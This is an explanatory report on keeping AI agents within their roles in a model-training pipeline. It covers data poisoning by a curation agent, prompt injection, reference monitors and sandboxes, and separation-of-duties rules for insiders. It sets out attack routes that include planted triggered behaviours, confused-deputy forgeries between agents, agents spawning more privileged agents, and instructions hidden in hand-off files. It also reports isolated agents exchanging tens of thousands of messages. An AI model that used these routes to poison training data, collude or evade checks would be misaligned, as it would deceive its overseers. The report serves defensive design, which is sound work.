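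In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a rival in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model retained about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters retained under 15 per cent. The two teams' results do not necessarily conflict, because one tested a general preference and the other a command tied to a trigger, and they used different models and post-training. But the results make it hard to predict how much a much larger model would retain.

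Poisoning is much easier for an insider. In the same paper, Graf and colleagues estimated that an outsider who tries to post a comment on a web page picked at random from a crawl has about a 0.13 per cent chance of getting the text into a training dataset. Only 3.4 per cent of the pages had comments, text extraction lost some of what the team inserted, and filters removed most of the rest. An outsider would therefore need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. R17's curation agent could save 250 files directly into the data after the filters have run.

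This also weakens Anthropic's argument, made when it published the 2025 results, that the findings would help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic reasoned partly that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the dataset. A curation agent has that access as part of its job. Anthropic also noted that defenders can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen the poison, but a random sample is unlikely to find it. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion word fragments. If the average document had 1,000 of them, a reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

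Limiting an agent to curation therefore controls where it can act but not what it writes. The storage service checks only that the agent may write to R17's dataset, so it accepts a file containing a planted instruction just as it accepts one containing a chemistry lesson.

The company can sometimes restrict what the agent writes. If the task is only to choose among existing documents, the agent could write a list of the ones to keep, and a fixed program could copy them unaltered from the raw data. The agent then couldn't add any text of its own, though it could still keep poisoned documents that someone else had placed in the raw data, or leave out useful ones. This does not work for fine-tuning, where the agent may have to write the examples itself. Fine-tuning sets are often small enough for another agent to check every example, which is at least better than checking only a sample.

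### Extra permission for a stated task

A fixed table works only if someone can predict what each agent will need. This is difficult when the task is open-ended, such as finding out why R17 is worse at arithmetic than the previous model, because the answer could lie in almost any column of the table. Booth and colleagues, who raised the general problem of applying least privilege to unpredictable agents, ask whether permissions could change automatically as an agent's situation changes. They are also concerned that an agent with permission to read each of two sources might combine them into a summary that is more sensitive than either.

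The usual reply is to keep the role narrow and give the agent extra permission for a stated task, which the Frontier Model Forum calls adaptive least privilege. On R17, the launching agent could ask to read the source of one garbled file and explain why. If the policy allows launching agents to request this and an approver agrees, the authorization server issues a token that covers only that document and expires after perhaps an hour. The log records the request, the reason and the approver.

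The stated reason for a request should not carry too much weight, because the model writes it, and a model under an attacker's influence can write a convincing one. Booth and colleagues list unanswered questions, including how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. It is safer to base the decision on what the agent is asking for. Read access to one source document could be routine, while a curation agent's request for the held-out tests could be unacceptable whatever the explanation.

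Expiry also works better for write access than for read access. It prevents further changes, but the agent may still have what it read in its working memory or notes. If an agent has seen held-out test questions, revoking its token is not enough, and the company should also shut down that instance and delete its notes.

An extra permission can also be more dangerous when combined with what the agent already has. The Frontier Model Forum describes what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A prompt injection can make an agent with all three send out the private data. One proposed safeguard is never to give an agent all three at once.

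The curation agent already has two of them, since R17's dataset is private and text from the web is untrusted. If it asked for ten minutes of internet access to download a file-conversion tool, granting the request would give it the third. An approver who looks only at the request could think it minor, so the approval screen should show everything the agent can already reach. A person could instead download the tool, check it and place it where the agent can use it.

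Temporary permissions also take up people's time. If launching agents ask for the same source documents every week, the role is probably too narrow, or the handover between roles is not working. By reviewing these requests regularly, the company would learn which cells in its table are wrong. If the scheme is meant to protect against Ana too, someone else should approve extra access for her agents.

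### What developers have published

Developers have published a fair amount about access to their research systems, but most of it covers people and ordinary software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices recommends least privilege for both. It also recommends separating duties, requiring two or more administrators for security-critical tasks, and avoiding permanent credentials. These principles suit R17 well, but the brief does not apply them to agents in different training roles.

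OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an internal service called AccessManager, which sends access requests to the approvers named in the company's policies. Access to storage holding sensitive model weights needs approval from more than one person, and grants for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. The policy for each resource can be strict or flexible. AccessManager also used GPT-4 to suggest narrow roles to staff who might otherwise have asked for broad ones, and people checked the suggestions.

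The post covers programs as well as people. Role-based rules limited what research workloads could do, and the network blocked outgoing connections that OpenAI had not specifically allowed. Changes to the infrastructure code needed more than one approver, a rule that would suit R17's training code. OpenAI allowed exceptions for research that needed them, if other controls compensated. It gave the highest priority to protecting unreleased model weights, mainly from theft. An insider can plant a hidden goal without taking anything out of the company, so preventing that depends more on who can change the data, the configuration and the tests.

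OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the Hugging Face incident, describes stricter controls. The company now requires stronger isolation for workloads that run model-written code. It has also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that people or programs keep even when not using them. These changes led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and in mid-August a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments.

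None of these OpenAI accounts describes separate identities for agents that curate data, launch runs or evaluate models. Anthropic has described the monitor that checks its agents' actions before they execute, but a monitor alone does not divide permissions between roles. Either company may use separate identities without saying so. Developers have reasons to keep security details private, and OpenAI openly withheld some from its 2024 post.

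The closest thing in OpenAI's plans is a tool for quickly finding and halting evaluation workloads across the company. According to OpenAI's technical report, the tool is in development and will select workloads by workload type, agent type or evaluation task. To do that, OpenAI will need a reliable record of what kind of agent is running where, and it could use the same record to decide what each agent may access.

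## Keeping each agent inside its role while it works

A permission table has no effect until a program checks each request against it and refuses those it rules out. The easiest way to apply R17's table, pasting the relevant row into each agent's instructions and telling the agent to follow it, would make compliance depend on the model's behavior, and prompt injection works by changing that behavior.

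### Why instructions cannot enforce a role

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) reviews 89 sources and concludes that a prompt cannot serve as an enforcement point. Training can make a model refuse improper requests more often, but nobody can verify how it will respond to every text an attacker might write. A model's refusal also leaves no record of a policy decision for an investigator to examine. In addition, training rewards a measurable proxy for what the designers want, and models sometimes learn to satisfy the proxy while defeating its purpose. The review therefore places the authorization decision outside the model. It still describes training models to resist improper requests as useful, because the outside checks then have fewer of them to handle.

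*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested how well an instruction works by itself. Three commercial models from different families received the same instruction to get explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1 per cent of the dangerous operations. The five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of the time, even at the setting that makes a model's output least random.

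Jing's headline figures, including the 78.1 per cent, count a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that the agent could end up granting its own request. A model that followed its prompt and asked a human for approval was therefore counted as having let the operation through. If an attentive person had answered these requests, fewer dangerous operations would presumably have gone ahead. Even so, one of the three models never refused anything outright.

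A reference monitor is a program that sits between the agent and everything the agent can affect, and allows or refuses each action. *Causality Laundering* (2026) lists the three classical requirements: every request must pass through the monitor, the agent must be unable to alter the monitor, and the monitor's rules must be clear enough for people to analyse and test. *Agenra* (2026) spells out the second requirement for agents. An agent may request an action, but it may not change the policy or issue an approval.

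A monitor lets the developer state a guarantee as a list of permitted actions, and the guarantee holds whatever the model tries to do. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports an experiment with two small open models behind such a monitor. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 156 attempts with the smaller model and 12 of 156 with the larger. All 14 successes came from one task, in which the policy permitted the action and the harm came from false content. Changing the model changed how often that attack worked but did not allow any new kind of attack.

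Like the role itself, the guarantee limits where R17's curation agent can write, but it cannot ensure that what the agent writes there is honest.

### One request, from the agent to the storage service

Suppose Ana's curation agent has cleaned a batch of documents and is ready to save it. The model writes a structured request that specifies the operation, file and destination. The agent's harness, an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls, passes this request to the monitor.

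*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the next steps in one such design. The monitor writes a description of the action, including its type, arguments and context, and adds the authenticated identity behind the request. It sends this description to the policy engine, which holds the rules and returns "allow" or "deny". On "allow", the monitor releases the request and can attach the credential at this point, so that the model never handles it. On "deny", the monitor blocks the request, and the agent gets a message saying it was denied.

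The rules can be specific. In a sample rule from the Coalition for Secure AI, an invoice agent may make a payment only if it is acting for an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. A rule for R17 might let a curation agent write a file only if the destination is R17's dataset and that dataset is not yet frozen for training. The policy engine should get these facts from the storage service, not from the agent. Surapani and colleagues warn that a decision can otherwise depend on information from the model the rule is supposed to control.

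The request then reaches the storage service, which makes its usual checks on the token as though no monitor existed. This duplicates work, but an agent that can run code may be able to contact the storage service without using its usual tools. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at the level of tool calls observes only the actions that an agent declares. The facts may also change after the policy engine's decision, for instance if somebody freezes the dataset a second later. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore requires checks at every step of a chain and again at the tool or data system that performs the action.

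The storage service could not keep an agent inside its role by itself, though. Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put a check, from a guard beside the model to the service that holds the data. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is less able to stop an agent that takes another route. A check at the service is hard to avoid but often has no information beyond who holds the credential. On R17, the storage service would treat a request to add 5,000 new documents as 5,000 permitted writes, while a monitor beside the agent could detect that the request doesn't fit the current task, which is to remove duplicates.

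Some harmful sequences consist entirely of permitted steps, such as reading a confidential file and then sending a message. To stop these, the monitor has to track what the agent has done. The Coalition suggests marking an agent as "tainted" once it has handled sensitive data and barring it from external services until someone clears the mark.

The company also has to decide what happens when the policy engine is down. For highly capable agents, the Coalition requires the gateway to refuse requests it cannot check, with a planned fallback such as stopping the agent or handing over to a person. On a shared training cluster, refusing requests could halt every team's work at once, so engineers will be tempted to let them through during an outage. If they do, an attacker who can cause an outage can bypass the checks.

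*Kairos* holds file changes in a staging area until the monitor releases them, but nobody can recall a message once it has gone to an outside party. When the monitor refuses a change, it must tell the agent, or the agent will carry on as if the change had been made. Refusals can also leak information, a problem *Causality Laundering* studies. If a curation agent gets "not permitted" for one file name in the test store and "no such file" for another, it learns that the first file exists. Returning the same answer for both would avoid this.

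A monitor can enforce only the rules that someone has written. *Agenra* acknowledges this limit. The mathematical proofs for its core checks show that the program applies its policy correctly, but the policy may still leave out something the company needed.

### The sandbox underneath

A monitor for tool calls doesn't control what happens inside a tool. If the curation agent is allowed to run a script to convert files, the monitor approves the script as one action, and the script may then open hundreds of files. A sandbox addresses this by restricting, at the operating system level, the files, network addresses and other programs that a process can reach.

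The restriction works because a program cannot open a file or a network connection by itself. It has to send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts these calls before the kernel executes them, so a denied operation never takes effect. It can block one bad step inside a script while the harmless steps proceed. Fixed rules cover what is safe or unsafe in any task. A language model evaluates other requests by whether the task needs them and whether they are safe, and the system stores each decision for the rest of the run. Using a model probably makes the sandbox more flexible, but the model's decisions lack the firm guarantee that fixed rules give.

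According to the Frontier Model Forum, the same prompt injection might do little harm if an agent is tightly sandboxed, but lead to data theft or unauthorised changes if the agent can reach many files and stored credentials. A sandbox can stop a command from deleting a whole disk, as Surapani and colleagues note, but it cannot determine whether sending a particular file is part of the agent's job.

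### Jing's test of a four-part design

Jing's main experiment measured how much these layers contribute when they work together. The design divides the path from a proposed action to its execution among four parts:

- The planner drafts the action.
- The policy gate allows it, denies it or asks a human. If nobody answers in time, the gate treats the silence as a refusal.
- The executor checks the approval again and carries out the action.
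- The auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The agent can submit an action as a form with fixed fields instead of a line of command text, so the gate does not have to interpret the text. The rules and the log are stored where the agent cannot write.

Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation, 31 attempts to misuse an approval and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Jing ran these cases on eight variants of the system, from one with no protection to the full design inside a sandbox.

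Of the 117 disguised attacks that could actually run, 98.3 per cent succeeded with direct execution. A simple gate that checked the text of commands reduced this to 43.6 per cent, and the full four-part design reduced it to 30.8 per cent. The deployed version adds only the operating-system sandbox to that design, so the sandbox accounts for the further fall to 7.7 per cent. On these figures, a developer that wrote careful role policies but ran its agents on ordinary, unconfined machines would be vulnerable to nearly a third of these attacks.

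The 7.7 per cent is a prediction from a program that imitates the sandbox. When Jing re-ran some of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect, or 7.6 per cent. The close match is partly luck, because the program had predicted that five of the re-run attacks would succeed, but five different ones did. A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing ran 88 attacks both with and without the real sandbox, which stopped 45 that otherwise went through and never made the outcome worse.

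The 7.7 per cent is not an overall failure rate for the system, because the deployed version did worse on another measure. Jing reports a "false allow" rate of 23.0 per cent, which is consistent with 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. Jing counts requests for human approval as allowed, so a person might have rejected some of these.

The deployed version also wrongly denied 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1 per cent. The first figure was 20.4 per cent, but a review found that the imitation sandbox had misclassified five harmless reads as writes. The gate itself denied none of the ordinary tasks. In all six cases, it allowed work in an area that the sandbox had closed. An engineer could fix this by making the two boundaries match. On R17, the same fault would appear if the role policy let the curation agent use a temporary folder that its sandbox did not include.

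Checks can make agents more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small, fixed checks raised the share of tasks that agents completed on one benchmark. A forbidden change can corrupt a database so badly that the agent can no longer finish its task, and the checks stopped agents before that point. On R17, a check could help in a similar way by keeping the curation agent from overwriting files it would need an hour later.

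Jing's numbers are a useful first measurement, but they come from one independent researcher who designed both the system and the test. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer-reviewed. All the tests ran on a single Windows machine and involved files and commands, not training runs. The study also excludes collusion between agents. It shows how well outside checks can hold one agent to its limits, but not what happens when several agents with different limits work together.

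### Approvals for one file and one use

Sometimes the gate requires a person's approval, which then becomes a credential itself. Suppose a reviewer reads and approves a change to R17's training code at 11:00, and the job starts at 15:00. The approval is useful only if the job runs the code the reviewer read.

In Jing's first version, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file behind it. The later version records a hash of the file when the gate makes its decision. The gate and the executor each recompute the hash before the file runs, and any mismatch voids the approval. When Jing added the executor's check, the system blocked 90.3 per cent of the 31 approval-misuse cases, up from 61.3 per cent.

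An approval also works only once. The executor itself marks the approval as used when it runs the file, so a failure elsewhere in the system cannot leave a used approval marked as unused. Before this change, the system blocked 77.8 per cent of attempts to reuse an approval, and afterwards it blocked all of them. Testing exposed both weaknesses and two other defects, all of which design reviews had missed. Anyone who builds a similar gate should probably try to misuse their own approvals before relying on them.

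Single-use approvals could become a nuisance in training, where jobs crash and need restarting. A reviewer who must approve each restart in the middle of the night will soon look for a way around the rule. The company could instead let one approval cover, say, three restarts of exactly the same job, and have the training service count them. This is slightly less strict but still prevents anyone from using the approval for a different job.

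A hash covers only the file it is computed from. If R17's configuration refers to "the latest version of the dataset", its hash stays the same even when the dataset changes. The configuration therefore needs to list the hash of each dataset, code version and starting model, so that approving one short file fixes everything the run will use.

None of this helps if the reviewer approves requests without reading them. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the reviewer the exact operation, the data it affects and the sources that influenced it, and giving options such as narrowing the request. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* adds a fixed limit on how many approval requests an agent can send, so that it cannot wear reviewers down. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests slipping known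 bad requests into the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. The company could then check how well review works, which it might otherwise take on trust.

### How separate agents can combine

The limits described so far apply to one agent at a time, but the Coalition for Secure AI lists a threat in which two or more agents pass data or relay calls and so "perform an action neither could perform alone". On R17, the evaluation agent can read the held-out tests but cannot change the dataset, while the curation agent can change the dataset but cannot read the tests. If the test questions reach the curation agent, the pair can prepare training data that makes the model look good on those questions, even though each agent stays within its row of the table.

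The agents can do this unintentionally. The evaluation agent might save its notes in a shared project folder because that seemed tidy, and the curation agent might read them for background. Surapani and colleagues compare the problem to an old one in databases, where a person asks a series of harmless questions and works out a protected fact from the answers. Checking each question separately doesn't help, because no single answer reveals the fact.

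The most obvious channel is shared storage, which includes scratch folders, caches and any long-term memory that several agents use. Text can sit in long-term memory for weeks before another agent reads it, and that agent may treat it as the company's own trusted notes. Direct messages are a second channel, whether the company provides them or the agents improvise them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

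Credentials can also pass between agents without anyone sending them. If the evaluation agent prints its token in an error log, and the curation agent can read that log, the curation agent may be able to use the evaluation role. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists reusing a credential from a different context as one of its main threats. The token's `cnf` field guards against this, but a forgotten API key has no such protection.

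The company can close many of these channels. Agents in different roles can run on separate machines with separate storage, and the launcher can delete an instance's notes when it finishes. A service that every role has to use, such as a log collector, can accept entries from all agents without letting them read one another's. The network can block connections between instances by default. These measures cost money and are somewhat inconvenient, but R17 does not need its agents to share a scratch folder.

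Messages are harder to ban completely because some are necessary, such as the launching agent's reports of garbled files to a curation agent. A form with fields for the file name, kind of fault and time would be enough for those reports, and would leave much less room for instructions or test questions than free text. Reid and colleagues recommend a readable record of each exchange between agents, listing the sender, receiver, objective and task. They propose it mainly to help human overseers follow what happened, but a policy engine could check the same fields.

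### The confused deputy

An agent can also get something done outside its role by asking another agent that has permission to do it. This is a form of the confused deputy problem.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could keep a statistics file there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler's permission allowed it to overwrite the records.

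According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using. It needed the licence to write the statistics but should have used only the user's authority to write the debugging output. His remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records could not have supplied one for that file.

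*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) precisely defines this problem for agents as one in which a person lacks permission for a resource, but the agent they command has permission and uses it to carry out the command. A service can test for this by checking the person's access as well as the agent's. This check would stop a colleague with no access to R17 from getting Ana's launching agent to change the run, but it would not stop Ana, who can start agents in all three roles.

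The same thing can happen between two agents. R17's curation agent cannot edit the run configuration, but it might send the launching agent a false message saying that the data team has approved a larger share for one file. If the launching agent then makes the change, the policy engine will allow it, because editing configurations is part of that agent's role. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes this pattern, in which an agent with more permissions accepts a forged message from one with fewer. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the weakness is widespread in leading multi-agent systems.

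According to Reid and colleagues, language models are especially prone to the confused deputy problem because developers do not generally train them to question the authority behind an instruction. Unlike Hardy's compiler, which behaved the same way every time, an agent might refuse a suspicious message and later accept a better-worded one.

Reid and colleagues' main rule is that output from another agent is never proof of authorization. Each privileged action needs its own check when it happens, including after a delay or a retry. On R17, the signed list that fixes the data mixture would provide that check, because the training service refuses any run that departs from the list. A message claiming that somebody approved a change would have no effect, even if the launching agent believed it. This approach is close to Hardy's remedy, since the signed list both identifies the datasets and gives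 permission to use them.

Reid and colleagues also describe a variant in which an agent starts a new agent with more permissions than its own and gives it the forbidden task. The launcher can prevent this by refusing to let an agent start another in a different role, or by giving the new agent no more authority than the agent that requested it. Without either restriction, Ana's curation agent could start an evaluation agent and have it do work that the curation role forbids.

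### Hand-offs that have to stay open

The company cannot close every channel between the roles, because R17 needs a dataset to pass from curation to training, a checkpoint from training to evaluation, and a report from evaluation to the person who decides on release. A malicious agent could use any of these files to affect the next stage, so each hand-off needs a check.

The basic check works much like the one for approvals. When a file is complete, the service that stores it signs a record of the file's hash, the instance that wrote it and the run it belongs to. The next service recomputes the hash and compares the record with its own policy before opening the file. The storage service should sign the record because an agent could sign a false account of where its data came from.

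| Hand-off | What a check can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset to training run | Which instance wrote each file, and that nobody has changed it since | That the text contains no planted behaviour |
| Configuration to training service | That it names only approved datasets, code and scoring programs | That the permitted settings leave the safety training intact |
| Checkpoint to evaluation | That R17's training job produced this file from this configuration | That the model has no hidden goal |
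| Report to release decision | That it describes the checkpoint up for release and includes every required test | That the tests look for the right behaviour |

These checks would stop several of the tricks an insider needs, because nobody could swap the dataset after approval, give the evaluators a clean checkpoint in place of the real one, or drop a required test from the report without causing a mismatch. To avoid a mismatch, an insider would have to compromise the service that signs the records, which no agent in R17's three roles can access.

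A check is reliable only if the records it uses are accurate. *Agenra* gives the example of a monitor that looks up an address correctly but gets the wrong one because someone has tampered with the directory. If someone can add a source to R17's list of approved data, every later check will accept files from that source.

The checks also reveal little about a file's content, and data files can carry messages. The launching agent may read R17's dataset, so a document in it could contain instructions for that agent. The evaluation agent reads the checkpoint's answers, and a model trained on doctored data might produce answers that contain instructions. The curation agent would then have sent instructions to the evaluation agent through the one file that must pass between their stages, without a shared folder or direct message.

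The company can reduce this risk by limiting what each agent sees of the files it handles. The launching agent could work from counts and summary statistics unless it has a fault to investigate. A fixed program could run the tests, score the answers and give the evaluation agent only the numbers. But the evaluation agent could then no longer read an odd answer and decide to look further, which is one of the better reasons to use an agent for evaluation. Reid and colleagues note that a layer that rewords messages between agents removes many hidden signals but not all. Such a layer would suit reports and requests better than training data, because rewording a document changes what the model learns from it.

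*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* recommends saving human review for questions a policy cannot decide, such as whether a report's content is true. On R17, people could reasonably read the evaluation report and perhaps all of a small fine-tuning set.

Testing each agent separately won't reveal these problems either. Reid and colleagues point out that agents that are safe individually can still fail as a group, and they recommend testing the assembled system by deliberately introducing faults where agents hand work to one another. For R17, a developer could add a harmless planted behaviour to a disposable copy of the dataset, run all three agents on it, and see which check, if any, catches it.

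## When one person starts agents in several roles

The checks described so far compare each request with the role of the agent making it. Ana's curation, launching and evaluation agents can pass every check and still carry out a single plan, because all three take their instructions from her. Rules that stop one person from controlling a whole process long predate AI agents, and they can work here too, provided the company applies them to Ana rather than to her agents.

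### Two rules from role-based access control

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and assigns people to those roles. When someone changes jobs, an administrator changes that person's role instead of editing a long list of permissions. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) set out a common model, which includes two rules for separating duties. According to NIST, US standards bodies adopted the model in 2004.

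Static separation of duties limits which roles a person may hold. An administrator specifies a set of conflicting roles and a number t, and the system refuses to assign anyone t or more roles from the set. If t = 2 and the set contains billing clerk and accounts receivable clerk, nobody can hold both roles. If t = 3 and the set contains four purchasing roles, a person may hold at most two of them.

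Dynamic separation of duties lets a person hold conflicting roles but not use them in the same session, meaning a period of work for which she has activated some of her roles. For example, an employee might be both a cashier and a cashier supervisor, who approves corrections to a cashier's open drawer. To act as supervisor, she must first drop the cashier role, which forces her to close the drawer.

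According to Ferraiolo and colleagues, duties are separated so that fraud and major errors cannot happen unless several people deliberately collude. Whether the rules achieve this depends on what the system counts as a user. Ferraiolo and colleagues define a user as a human being. They say the concept could extend to "machines, networks, or intelligent autonomous agents", but leave these out for simplicity.

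That simplification matters a great deal for R17. If users are people, conflicting roles must belong to different people, and an insider who needs both has to find an accomplice. If the company counts each agent instance as a user, the same rule ensures only that two instances take part, and Ana can start both herself.

### Counting roles by person

Suppose the company declares R17's three roles mutually exclusive, so that no user may hold more than one. Its access system has an account for each agent instance and checks each account against the rule separately. The last row of this table shows the same check applied to Ana.

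| Who the rule applies to | Roles held | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Curation instance | curation | pass |
| Launching instance | launching | pass |
| Evaluation instance | evaluation | pass |
| Ana, through all three instances | curation, launching, evaluation | fail |

To get the last row, the company has to map each agent to its originating human, the person whose request started it. If one agent started another, the mapping follows the chain back to a person. The company then combines the roles of each person's agents. If h(a) is the human behind agent a, and R(a) is the set of roles agent a holds, then person p holds the union of R(a) over all agents for which h(a) = p. The union should also include any role that p uses under her own login. Otherwise, Ana could edit the dataset by hand and leave the rest to an agent.

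Because this is a union, twenty curation agents still give Ana only one role. The rule doesn't limit how many agents she can use or how much work they do, as long as they all do the same kind of work on R17.

### How many people a run needs

The limit on roles per person determines the smallest number of people who can complete a process. Suppose the process needs n roles and nobody may hold more than m of them. A group of p people can cover at most p × m roles, so they can cover all n only if p × m is at least n. The minimum is therefore n/m, rounded up to a whole number. For R17, n is 3:

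| Most roles one person may hold (m) | n/m | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

A limit of three restricts nothing, and it describes Ana's present position. The formula also works for accounts, so the company can mistake separate accounts for separate people. With m = 1, the system correctly reports that R17 needs three accounts, but Ana controls all three.

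Sabotaging a run may take a different number of people than completing it. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri distinguish a separation policy, which is an objective such as "no one person can complete this sensitive task", from a rule that makes certain roles mutually exclusive, which is only a mechanism for achieving that objective. They complain that the literature often gives both the same name. An administrator who confuses them may enforce a rule perfectly without achieving the objective. In 1997, Simon and Zurko had already found no single accepted meaning of "separation of duty".

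The sensitive task on R17 is to plant a behaviour and hide it, which requires being able to change both what the model learns and what the evaluation report contains. The evaluation role can change the report. The curation and launch roles can each change what the model learns, since the launching agent writes the run configuration. Sabotage therefore takes only the evaluation role and one of the other two. If the company sets m = 2, completing R17 takes two people, but one of them could hold both curation and evaluation, plant the behaviour, and suppress the test result while an honest colleague launches the run.

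Li and colleagues give a procedure that avoids this mistake. The company lists the permissions the sensitive task needs, finds every set of roles that provides them all and contains no unnecessary role, and requires more than one person to hold the roles in each set. R17 has two such sets, curation with evaluation and launching with evaluation, so nobody who curates or launches may also evaluate. Ana could then run the curation and launching agents, as long as someone else evaluates R17.

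This arrangement needs two people, while a strict limit of one role per person needs three. The third person can add a check on the data mixture. If the curation agent fixes the mixture in a signed list and the training service makes the launching agent follow it, the list lets one person check another only when different people control those agents. Under either version, a dishonest curator can still poison the data, and the main obstacle is an evaluator she does not control.

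No rule about who holds which role will help if a single role provides both abilities. A role can gain both over time, for example if someone gives the launching role permission to correct a badly formatted evaluation report and never revokes it. The company therefore has to repeat the analysis whenever a role's permissions change. Li and colleagues prove that even checking whether a set of pairwise exclusions enforces a two-person policy is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The calculation is trivial with three roles on one run, and a company with hundreds of roles could use standard solvers, which usually work well.

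### Restricting the roles Ana may start

The simplest fix is to apply the static rule when Ana asks for an agent. The launcher already checks whether she may start a curation agent for R17. If the company removes her right to start launching and evaluation agents for that run, she cannot get all three kinds, however many agents she asks for.

The check has to cover rights Ana has indirectly. Many companies arrange roles in a hierarchy, so that a senior role inherits the rights of the roles below it. If Ana is "R17 lead" and that role inherits the right to start all three kinds of agent, a check on her directly assigned roles would find only one role. The NIST proposal therefore applies static separation to inherited roles as well as assigned ones. R17 could still have a lead, but that role could not include the right to start all three kinds of agent.

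Applying the rule company-wide would restrict people more than necessary. If Ana could never evaluate any run because she was once a curator, the company would lose her judgment on runs where she has no conflict. Assigning roles separately for each run would be better.

Even then, the restriction applies only to the rights Ana has at any one time. Li and colleagues describe an employee, Bob, who may order goods. After he places an order, the company withdraws that permission and lets him authorise payments instead. Bob can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Ana could likewise use the rights of both roles on R17 if her manager moved her from curation to evaluation while it was still training, perhaps just because the evaluation team was short of people.

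### Forbidding two roles at once

A company might instead use dynamic separation, which would let Ana start any kind of agent for R17 but only one kind at a time. This would hardly inconvenience her, because curation, training and evaluation already happen in sequence. She could run the curation agent on Monday and shut it down, start the training run on Tuesday, and ask for an evaluation agent when the run finished on Friday.

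The dataset remains after the curation agent is shut down, and the next two stages depend on it. Shutting down the agent therefore doesn't work like closing the cash drawer, which settles the account before the employee changes roles.

The formal rule may not even stop Ana from running all three agents together. Ferraiolo and colleagues describe limits on roles active "within or across a user's sessions", but their mathematical definition applies to each session separately. If every agent instance has its own session, each session contains one role and satisfies the definition. Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of rule does not enforce separation of duties at all, because each session belongs to one user. A task that needs several people must therefore span several sessions, and limiting the roles in each session doesn't control who performs the whole task.

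They consider dynamic separation a form of least privilege instead, which Ana's agents already have because each of them holds a single role.

### Remembering who worked on each run

To stop Ana from working through the roles in sequence, the company needs a record of what she has already done. Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) describes a rule from finance that depends on such a record. An analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor. Files on competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class, and each analyst may access only one company's files in each class.

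A new analyst can open any file, because she hasn't seen any yet. Once she opens the files of Oil Company A, the system denies her those of Oil Company B, but she can still open a bank's. The system must record each access in a table with a row for every analyst and a column for every file. Before it grants a request, it checks the analyst's row for files that conflict with the one requested.

The three stages of each training run (curation, launch and evaluation) would form a separate conflict class. If Ana starts with R17's curation, the system would bar her from launching or evaluating R17, but she could still take any one stage of the next run. The system would keep this history after her agents shut down and after she changes jobs, so she couldn't get around the restriction by waiting or by moving to the evaluation team.

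Brewer and Nash also define a user as a human being who causes a transaction, and they warn against keeping a separate history for each combination of user and program. With separate histories, an analyst could open one oil company's files with one program and a competitor's with another. If R17's history has one row for each agent instance, Ana has the same loophole, because every new agent she starts has a blank record.

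The company must also decide what counts as working on a stage. A sensible compromise is to count any change to an artefact and any reading of the held-out tests. If starting an agent were enough to count, Ana could lose her chance to evaluate R17 by clicking the wrong button. If only changes counted, she could have an evaluation agent read the held-out tests and then curate the data with the questions in mind. Brewer and Nash count every access, because the harm they want to prevent comes from what an analyst knows.

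If people choose their own stages, a team can end up with nobody allowed to do one of them. The minimum number of analysts equals the number of companies in the largest conflict class, but Brewer and Nash point out that more may be needed if several analysts choose the same company. On a team of three, if everyone fixes a few documents in R17's dataset on the first day, nobody is left who may evaluate the run. The team should therefore assign the stages before anyone starts.

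### Three people and three runs

Suppose Ana has two colleagues, Ben and Chloe, and the team trains three models from scratch. Each person can take a different role each time:

| Run | Curation | Launching | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R17 | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
| R18 | Ben | Chloe | Ana |
| R19 | Chloe | Ana | Ben |

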